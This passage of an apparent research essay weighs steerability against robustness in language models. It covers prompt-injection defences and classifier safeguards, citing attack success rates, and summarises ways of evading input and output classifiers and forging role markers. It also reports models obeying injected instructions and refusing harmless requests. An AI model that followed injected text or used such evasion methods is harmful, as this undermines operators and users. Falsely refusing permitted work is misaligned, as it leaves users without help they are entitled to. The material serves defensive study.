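|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The last column gives side effects as a share of the text's total movement. Training cut the total error by 60 percent but left side effects about the same. The original model's figure also makes it look better than it is, because the model returned 13.2 percent of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Rewarding only the absence of side effects made the model worse at doing what users asked for.

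Before the training, side effects were larger on requests that didn't suit the model's habit than on requests that did. The training shrank this gap from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues read as better separation of the two attributes. But the gap shrank mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the requests that suited the habit. On the others, they barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. The experiments show that control over one attribute can disturb another, but they included no attacks, so they don't show whether it would also disturb refusal.

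### Steering between helpfulness and harmlessness

Some developers want a setting that moves a model between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two reasons such settings work unevenly.

The first is an *optimization gap*. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score, and the direction that improves helpfulness can reduce harmlessness. When the two goals conflict, the model learns to behave well at some settings and erratically at others.

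The other is a *geometric gap*. Suppose model A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, model B scores 0 and 1, and model C scores 0.4 on both. The usual method gives helpfulness a weight *w* and harmlessness a weight 1 − *w*, then picks the model with the highest weighted sum. Model C always gets 0.4, and the better of A and B always gets at least 0.5, so no weight ever selects C. As the user changes *w*, the selected model jumps from one extreme to the other, even though neither A nor B beats C on both scores. A rule that minimizes the larger weighted shortfall from a perfect score would pick C at equal weights.

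Both gaps come from the training method. The study found that fixing only one was not enough in its setting, and it evaluates a method that addresses both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proves that its method for resolving conflicting updates reaches a point where no small change improves every objective, while respecting the weights the user chose. *PEO* (2025) found that blending a helpful model with a harmless one always sacrifices some of one quality, and that its method beat the blends on both. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports more helpfulness than earlier methods at about the same harmlessness, with smooth control in between. Because new methods keep improving the trade-off, the best results so far reflect the methods tried and may not be a fixed limit.

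Even a better setting can be misused, depending on who can change it. In *ParetoHqD* (2025), a model set entirely to helpfulness gave very useful answers that could contain harmful information. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that hostile users could deliberately steer its model towards harmful content. If the setting is ordinary text in the prompt, anyone who learns the format can type it.

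## Experiments that give control its own input channel

Language models normally have only one input, so developers need to add another to create a setting that only operators can change. A chat program joins the system prompt, the user's message and any web pages into a single string, with short markers between them, and splits it into tokens. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The word "delete" has the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it, so the model has to infer who is giving the order from the surrounding text, which an attacker can also write.

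*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for instructions and data to share one embedding table. Separate embeddings would double the table's size, and training them would require a lot of text with every word labeled as instruction or data, which text from the web doesn't have.

Other technologies have had this problem and solved it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early payphones, which signaled to the exchange that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone down the same line as the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, where callers could not imitate them with sound. Two-degree-of-freedom controllers similarly take the command and the measurement through different inputs. The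 floor on attackers' reach holds only while attackers can send everything that operators can, and a separate channel removes that condition.

### Training models to rank their sources

An early remedy changed the training but kept the single input stream. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. They trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between instructions to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text returned by tools. OpenAI then used the method in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and weights violations by severity during training.

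A model trained this way still recognizes ranks from markers in the token stream, so an attacker can try to forge the markers. StruQ makes forgery much harder. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a small program joins them with reserved tokens that ordinary text can't produce. The program also deletes any text in the data that spells a marker, and repeats the deletion in case removing one marker has created another.

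Chen and colleagues then trained the model to use the markers. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they changed only the examples that came with data. They hid a second instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake reply to the first, and always trained the model to ignore the hidden instruction.

The StruQ paper tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks with an injected order to print "Hacked!". The strongest handwritten attack, which copies the real markers and fakes a finished reply, succeeded 96 percent of the time against the undefended models and never against StruQ. No handwritten attack succeeded against StruQ more than 2 percent of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. When another language model kept rewriting the injection, StruQ reduced the success rate from 97 to 9 percent on Llama and from 100 to 36 percent on Mistral. GCG, which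 uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of characters, succeeded against StruQ 58 percent of the time on Llama and 56 percent on Mistral.

The defence barely reduced the models' usefulness. GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's answers to a reference model's 67.2 percent of the time before the training and 67.6 percent after. For Mistral, the figures were 80.0 and 78.7 percent.

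Chen and colleagues also tried different training mixtures on Llama without the reserved tokens. The undefended model won 67.2 percent of the comparisons, and the best of six handwritten attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time. With training on plain injections and fake replies, the model won 66.0 percent and the best attack succeeded 0 percent of the time. With training to reject any input containing fake markers, the model won 60.3 percent and the best attack succeeded 70 percent of the time. This last mixture made the model both less useful and less robust than the undefended one, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed tradeoff between usefulness and robustness.

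Because StruQ was weak against automated attacks, some of the same researchers developed *SecAlign* (2024), which trains the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the injected one. GCG almost never broke it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the success rates for both defences were based mainly on the single "Hacked!" command. On another benchmark, a version of GCG adapted to the defences scored about 0.20 higher than the ordinary version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

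Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, then broke SecAlign 75 percent of the time on Mistral and 57 percent on Llama-3. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can see the whole prompt, which they admit is often unrealistic. Their success rates tended to rise with longer injections, and a web page can hold a long one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for defences against jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

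StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data in the input, but the model still mixes the two in its internal computation. Its resistance to injected instructions therefore depends on what it learned in training, and an attacker with enough attempts can find text that the training didn't prepare it for.

### Marking every token inside the model

ASIDE uses the embeddings to distinguish instructions from data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, while the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) becomes (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃), and so on for the remaining coordinates. This adds no parameters. The application decides which text counts as data, so if it marks an email as data, nothing an attacker writes in that email can stop the rotation.

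Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. To measure separation, they placed a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over models with the same training and ordinary embeddings. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for one set of injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent for another.

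The effect on steerability differed from model to model. Qwen3-8B carried out 66.3 percent of legitimate instructions with ASIDE and 58.9 percent without it, and the average attack success rate fell on all eight sets of attacks, though by only 0.1 points on one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of instructions carried out fell by 7 points. On Mistral 7B, which gained the most separation, it fell from 45.0 to 25.3 percent. Zverev and colleagues think the Mistral result is an artefact of a brittle test, because another measure of answer quality rose slightly. Even if the Mistral loss is real, ASIDE made Qwen3-8B both more steerable and more robust with the same starting weights and training examples.

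ASIDE also shows that a clear label isn't enough to stop injections. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens as early as the first layer, but one set of injections still succeeded 41.3 percent of the time. The model had only partly learned to use this distinction. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model followed it nearly twice as often, so the label did have some effect.

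All of these tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B and found that its task performance fell sharply. The model completed only 10 percent of the user's tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks, because it couldn't produce usable tool calls.

Shilov and colleagues compared it with SecAlign and with their own method, which modifies *attention*, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones through many parallel *heads*. Their method multiplies each head's attention to untrusted tokens by a learned factor, so that a head that detects instructions can exclude untrusted text while other heads still process it. The table gives their results for GPT-OSS-20B, including scores on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and the best success rate of a language model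 trained to write injections.

| Version | MMLU-Pro, question alone | MMLU-Pro, after five worked examples | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.0% | 68.3% | 97% |
| SecAlign | 71.6% | 59.4% | 85% |
| ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% | – |
| Attention gates | 72.3% | 67.2% | 10% |

SecAlign and ASIDE look harmless when the model is tested on a question alone, but damaging when examples precede the question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that both methods changed too much of the model using only single-exchange data. Their own method, which uses gates, trains 18,432 parameters on similar data, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. If they are right, crude training caused the loss, and the gates avoided most of it while giving much better protection.

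An attacker with the model's weights still reached a 50 percent success rate against the gates, using roughly three times as much computing as the undefended model required. This limit may also apply to *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which likewise attaches labels outside the model. It cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 50.71 to 1.44 percent, and attributes the drop to the fact that no string of text can change its own label. But an attacker doesn't need to change the label if the model still responds to some text that carries it.

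### A separate encoder from the start of training

These defences all modify a model that learned to read everything in one stream. Castillo and colleagues instead trained a model from the beginning with a separate control input. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, consists of a *decoder*, which reads and writes text in the usual way, and an *encoder*, which reads a list of signals about what the next stretch of text should contain. Every layer of the decoder receives the encoder's output, but nothing passes back, so text can't alter the encoder's representation of the signals.

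The signals come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each ideally responding to one recognizable concept. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B, used GPT-5.6 Luna to discard the unclear ones, merged remaining features with similar meanings, and kept 844 groups. They cut the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens and labelled each segment with some of the groups it contained and some it lacked.

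A model could ignore these labels if the earlier text already made the next segment predictable. To prevent this, the researchers cut the documents at 15 percent of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so that a passage about whales might lead into one about tax. At those points, the labels were the best guide to what came next. When nobody is steering, the model predicts its own labels for each new segment.

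Castillo and colleagues explain the expected robustness with a simple formula. Suppose that a training set mixes two kinds of text, Wikipedia and Reddit, and let *f* be the kind. An ordinary model has to guess *f* from the text so far:

*p*(next word | text) = Σ_*f* *p*(next word | text, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text)

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 1 percent on Wikipedia and 20 percent on Reddit. If the model guesses that a text is 90 percent likely to be from Wikipedia, it gives the word a probability of 2.9 percent. If an attacker adds Reddit-like sentences until the model guesses that Reddit is 90 percent likely, the word's probability rises to 18.1 percent. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts relies on the same mechanism. A model that receives *f* as an input doesn't need to guess, so the attacker can't raise the probability this way.

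Attacks in the text can still work in another way, because the text also appears in *p*(next word | text, *f*). Castillo and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the signals can't reach as low a training loss as one that reads them, so training favors using the signals. The proof doesn't establish how firmly the model will follow them under attack, so the researchers had to test that.

### Attacks on Mancelle

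They steered Mancelle towards concepts such as rental services or electrical circuits, deriving the signals either from example replies with and without the concept or from a one-sentence description of it. They mainly compared it with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which had over 20 times as much training as Mancelle, and with Pythia-2.8B, which is closer to it in ability.

Mancelle had also trained on 361,018 conversations in which the replies followed a given concept, and this training alone might explain its results. To check, the researchers trained Pythia on the same conversations with the concept written into the prompt, either as an instruction or as a list of attributes and their levels.

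The attackers added text to the user's message to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight rewordings for each concept. In the second, the researchers trained a separate attacker model for each concept. In the third, they directly optimized the numerical embeddings of four artificial tokens, which a user can't do by typing. For the first and third attacks, the table gives the judge's concept scores, out of 2, before and after the attack. For the second, it gives the number of well-established concepts that the trained attacker undid.

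| Model and steering method | Reworded prompts | Trained attacker | Artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 2 of 37 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Mancelle, from a description | 1.16 → 1.02 | 1 of 33 | 1.21 → 0.97 |
| Pythia trained with instructions | 1.66 → 1.41 | 21 of 47 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Pythia trained with attributes | 1.26 → 0.92 | 11 of 33 | 1.23 → 0.44 |
| Qwen, prompted | 1.24 → 0.32 | 37 of 39 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
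| SmolLM3, prompted | 1.22 → 0.24 | 36 of 38 | 1.22 → 0.41 |

Against reworded prompts, Mancelle kept 92 and 88 percent of its concept score under its two methods, while the prompted models, Qwen and SmolLM3, kept 26 and 19 percent. Those last two figures overstate how much steering remained, because some replies touch on the concept without steering, and an unsteered reply scores about 0.3. The attack therefore removed essentially all of the steering from Qwen and SmolLM3. Their replies also became more fluent under attack.

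The Pythia results show that some of the benefit comes from the training conversations rather than the separate input. Pythia trained with instructions steered more strongly than Mancelle. It still scored higher after the reworded prompts (1.41 against 1.23), although it kept a smaller share of its original score (85 percent). Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours this model because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Under stronger attacks, it did worse than Mancelle. The trained attacker undid nearly half of its concepts, and the artificial tokens lowered its score to 0.56.

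A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the design. Castillo and colleagues compared Mancelle-400M, which has 412 million parameters, with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model they trained on the same source documents with the same recipe. Without an attack, Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51. The ordinary model's best score with fluent output was 0.93, using a small fine-tune for each concept. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 when steered from examples, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. The two models kept similar shares of their original scores, but the ordinary model started from a much lower score.

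The scores come from an automatic judge and are noisy. Human raters gave exactly the same concept score as the judge 60 percent of the time, though they agreed with each other only 54 percent of the time. This noise could hide small differences, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as that between 2 of 37 concepts and 21 of 47.

### What the separate encoder doesn't protect, and what it costs

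An attacker who can write into the model's internals can undo much of the steering. At 14 of Mancelle's layers, each token adds its own extra vector. When the researchers allowed the artificial tokens to have any vectors at those layers, only 28 percent of the concept score remained. These vectors were far outside the range of any real token. Limiting the attack to real tokens removed almost none of the score, so the attack doesn't work for people who can only type.

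They also subtracted each concept's direction from the internal state while the model ran. As long as the replies stayed reasonably fluent, this removed up to 39 percent of the concept score when they steered Mancelle from examples. It removed up to 65 percent from ordinary activation steering but only 11 percent from prompting on Qwen. Prompting, the weakest method against text attacks, was therefore among the strongest against this one.

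General ability fell as well. On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and coding, Mancelle-3B got 0.317 and the ordinary fine-tuned Pythia got 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this small gap to repeated training data. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the published training settings, Mancelle-400M and the ordinary model of the same size both went through their data between two and three times, yet Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221. Mancelle-400M also solved 1.2 percent of a set of programming problems, against 10.4 percent for the ordinary model. An ordinary model with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M and no encoder scored 0.213, so the smaller decoder doesn't explain the gap either.

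The signals may cause the loss. In training, Mancelle learns to rely on accurate information about the next segment. In normal use, it has to predict that information from the text so far, so the prediction adds nothing the text didn't already contain. If this is the cause, the loss comes from this way of training a control channel, and more data may not remove it.

Using more data would also take a lot of computing. Labelling took 5 to 10 percent of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, even though the model reused its 54 billion tokens. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

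The channel also says less than a system prompt can. Its 844 groups of features can push a reply towards rental services, but they have no obvious way to express "never quote a price without tax". Asking for the absence of something in words backfired, since a description of replies that avoid a concept steered the model towards it. (Reversing the signals for the concept did work.)

All the attacks on Mancelle-3B took place at the highest steering strength, where the operator's signals completely replace the model's own predictions. At half that strength the steering had barely any effect, with a score of 0.37 when derived from examples. A setting in between would mix in the model's predictions from the text, which an attacker might influence. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect that exploiting it would require access to the weights.

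### Whether the vulnerability goes away or moves

These results contradict a strict law that more steerability always means less robustness, regardless of other factors. Steerability and robustness rose together in both ASIDE on Qwen3-8B and the 400-million-parameter comparison, and both experiments come close to changing only the means of control.

This refutation covers only one kind of robustness. In the Mancelle experiments, a robust model is one that keeps the operator's concept when a user's text opposes it, which is the kind of robustness that conflicts least with steerability. Castillo and colleagues didn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests, or whether steering it towards a harmless concept weakens refusals, as the compliance and JSON vectors did. An operator, or anyone with the operator's access, could presumably steer the model towards harmful content just as firmly.

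The measured losses in general ability don't look like a fixed trade-off, which is evidence against a version of the law that adds general ability to the total. Mancelle lost much more at 400 million parameters than at 3 billion, and the attention gates lowered GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU-Pro score by about one point while cutting the trained attacker's success rate from 97 to 10 percent.

The better reply is that the vulnerability has moved to another access route, which is partly true. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that once models learn to trust privileged labels, correct labelling becomes a security requirement. It describes attacks that forge the labels so that a tool's output looks like a higher-ranking message. Similarly, whoever controls Mancelle's signals controls the model more firmly than a prompt would allow.

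Moving a vulnerability can also shrink it, because the new route may be open to far fewer people. Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker would have to break into the operator's software to send Mancelle its signals. Attacks that rely on access to the weights are mostly an old weakness, since that access was dangerous before anyone added a control channel. The telephone companies also moved their problem into ordinary software. A program can record where a piece of text came from without understanding it, whereas a classifier placed around a model has to judge what the text means.

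I would therefore treat most of the weakness to injected text as a design fault wherever the software knows which text has authority.

A trade-off remains when the software has no way to separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues limit StruQ to applications that call a model through code, because people chatting with an assistant are unlikely to mark the instructions in their messages. Neither label works when a user asks an agent to install a program by following a README file that a stranger wrote. The agent can't do the job if the file is labelled as data, and labelling it as instructions exposes the agent to anything else the stranger added.

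## Evidence from deployed systems

Pasted text causes the same problem as that README file. When someone copies an email into a chat and asks for a summary, the model receives both the request and the email as the user's own words. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, handles pasted text worse than earlier Claude models, although it is at least as good as its predecessor at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages.

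Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which publishes the company's tests of the model, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card but is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that fetched and pasted text reach the model differently. Anthropic's software marks a fetched web page as the output of a tool, which gives the model a sign that the text came from elsewhere. A pasted email has no such mark, and Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends adding one.

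The result is consistent with a shared channel causing the weakness, but the channel can't be the whole cause, because Opus 5 received pasted text in the same way and resisted it better. Perhaps training made Opus 5.5 more likely to act on anything in a user's message. That would be a trade-off, in which authorized and unauthorized steerability rose together. However, the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that training had this effect.

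The same card reports another apparent trade-off. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards. The model helped with harmless and *dual-use* security tasks (those useful to both defenders and attackers) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It seems to have become more willing to help with security work of every kind. In production, separate filters block some requests. Anthropic has temporarily given those filters a wider safety margin while it works to reduce their false alarms, so for now they also block some innocent requests.

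### A year of releases

Most of the newer models in the table below resisted attacks better than the models they replaced. Each row compares two models on the same measure because scores from different tests aren't comparable.

| Newer model | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.5 | Injections against a coding agent, 200 attempts | 17.5% → 0% |
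| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | Opus 4.6 | Instruction-following | Better |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 4.7 | Resistance to injections, without added safeguards | Worse |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Sonnet 4.6 | Resistance to injections | Better |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Sonnet 4.6 | False refusals | More |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injections, 15 attempts | 5.5% → 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Opus 5 | Resistance to injections through tools and web pages | Similar or better |
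| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Opus 5 | Resistance to injections in pasted text | Worse |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack jailbreaks not refused | 41% → 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | False refusals | Fewer |

The coding figures come from *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article about Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results from Gray Swan, an AI security firm.

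The two OpenAI rows are the strongest evidence in the table that a model can become safer against jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. Refusals of disallowed cyber requests rose from 59 to 91.5 percent, which OpenAI credits to new training techniques. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model also refused harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rise doesn't seem to come from refusing almost everything. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that neither property got worse.

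Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports better resistance to prompt injections and more refusals of malicious coding requests, but also more refusals of harmless ones. Some of the added safety may therefore be general caution. Opus 5, released less than a month later, combined high safety scores with one of the lowest rates of false refusal, according to its card. A safe model evidently doesn't need the extra refusals seen in Sonnet 5, though Opus 5 is also larger and more expensive.

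There is less direct evidence on steerability. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 followed instructions better than Opus 4.6. The fall in resistance reported in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 came one release later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside its given boundaries. Keeping within an operator's limits is a form of authorized steerability, and it improved in the same release as resistance to most injections. The other models became more capable, but the comparisons of task completion and attack success showed that capability is a poor measure of steerability.

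Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model Anthropic designed for quick and repetitive work, resists injections better than before and is also better at finding software vulnerabilities. Its resistance to injections and its ability to do harm rose together, which is another reason to measure them separately.

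These releases show that commercial developers can improve control and robustness together. But much more than the means of control usually changes between releases, so they don't refute a strict conservation law and can't show that better instruction-following caused the gains.

### Why one score can mislead

A model's measured robustness depends on how many attempts the test allows, and attackers can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92 percent.

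Repeating an attack on Opus 4.5 helps a great deal, but less than it would if each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success. In that case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 percent of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99 percent. The measured rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, so some test cases must be far harder to break than others.

Robustness also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the coding test, even after 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent of the time with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted injections well in chat but was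 easier to attack through tools and outside content. An operator who read only the coding or chat results would underestimate the risk in these other settings.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in a later test of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent. The true rate could be higher, because attackers look for whatever the test left out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

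Tests also change between releases. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests, and part of the improvement reported for Sonnet 5 came from a new benchmark. A model can score lower than its predecessor because the test became harder, or higher because developers trained against attacks like those in the test. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing every model under the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst there, although Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. That claim is consistent with the contest result because Google was comparing Gemini 2.5 with its own earlier models.

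### The same model with different training

OpenAI ran a cleaner comparison on GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model. It gave the model extra reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions from different sources, while an automated attacker kept generating new examples. In OpenAI's ranking, system messages outrank messages from the developer who builds a product, which in turn outrank the user's messages. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published, with higher numbers better on every row:

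| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in the system message | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Keeping system instructions against a user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Keeping developer instructions against a user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Keeping system instructions against a developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding false refusals, on a test from the training project | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding false refusals, on TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
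| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first row measures authorized steerability, and the next two measure how well that control holds when a user opposes it. All three rose after the same starting model received additional training. Because only that training differed, this is much better evidence than the series of releases against a strict trade-off between steerability and robustness. The perfect score on false refusals is less impressive because that test comes from the same project as the training data, and on TensorTrust the rate hardly changed.

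The results in the last two rows got worse, and the table doesn't show why. A defender of the law could say that the model lost general chat quality in exchange for control and robustness. However, an extra round of training that rewards only the handling of conflicts can easily make replies less pleasant, and a developer might recover the loss by rewarding chat quality at the same time. To test these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with ordinary conversations mixed in and see whether the loss remained.

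### Filters around the model

Developers can also make a system more robust without changing the model, by adding a filter, or *classifier*, that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. Several companies sell their models with such filters. Google Cloud warns customers that motivated attackers may defeat instructions in the system prompt, and recommends pairing those instructions with content filters. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available in October 2026, added real-time screening.

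Much of a system's robustness can lie outside the model, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the filters on Fable, the general-use version, block some harmless work in those fields. Someone asking for help with a recipe would get the same model, with the same steerability, with either version.

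Filters also helped with Opus 4.8, where Anthropic's production safeguards made up for the model's regression. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had become worse at responding to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this through an operator control, the system prompt of its chat product, and a less steerable model would have been harder to correct this way.

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2025 version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output as it was generated. When the rules change,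 the researchers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* identifies two weaknesses in that design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also ask for the answer in disguised language, which looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the question. These attacks often also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two attacks of this kind to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

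The first repair was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It made attacks harder but used 50 percent more computing than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it, to pass on only suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

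In the final version, the first check is a probe on the protected model's internal state. The model has already computed that state, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token by the paper's estimate, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, which combines its own score with the probe's. Unlike a steering vector, a probe only reads the internal state, so it can't accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

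Testers looked for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of them. The computing figures are relative to the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
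| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Only the exchange classifier on its own used extra computing to gain robustness, so its result does not show that safety always requires more computing. If the rebuilt 2025 design added as much computing as the original (23.7 percent), the final version adds less than 1 percent.

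The evidence that robustness improved is weaker than the evidence that cost fell. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but testers sent it far fewer queries. If it were no better than the 2025 design, there would still be a more than 10% chance of their finding at most one vulnerability. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, which is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. The systems are also harder to compare because the researchers changed the test questions and the testers' rewards between tests, and the filters protected different Claude models.

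No paid tester found a single attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Paid testers had also found no such attack on the earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the reward programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools. After an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, the final version could still have weaknesses that a longer or more expert search would reveal.

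The safeguards also refuse some requests from innocent users. The final system refused 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000, though some of those may have been harmful. The original system refused 0.38 percent, but a rebuilt version of it refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop did not come from the newest design. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

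Any given classifier imposes a trade-off, because someone has to choose the score at which it blocks a conversation. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, as with the wider margin on Opus 5.5. But a better classifier gives fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so the size of the trade-off depends on the technology.

The filter doesn't change how the operator's system prompt works in the conversations it lets through. A company can still change the model's tone, language or task without making the external classifier easier to evade. Those changes might affect a probe, because a strong steering vector would shift the internal states the probe reads. Anthropic's filters cover only a narrow group of dangerous subjects. They don't protect a weather assistant's rule against travel advice, and they wouldn't stop an injected instruction to forward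 a private email.

### Hosted models and open weights

A filter works only if attackers can't switch it off. The company that hosts a model controls the filter, and can also watch for repeated attacks and restrict the people who make them, so an attacker who needs a hundred attempts may lose the account before succeeding. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later analysis of conversations, and applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers high-risk.

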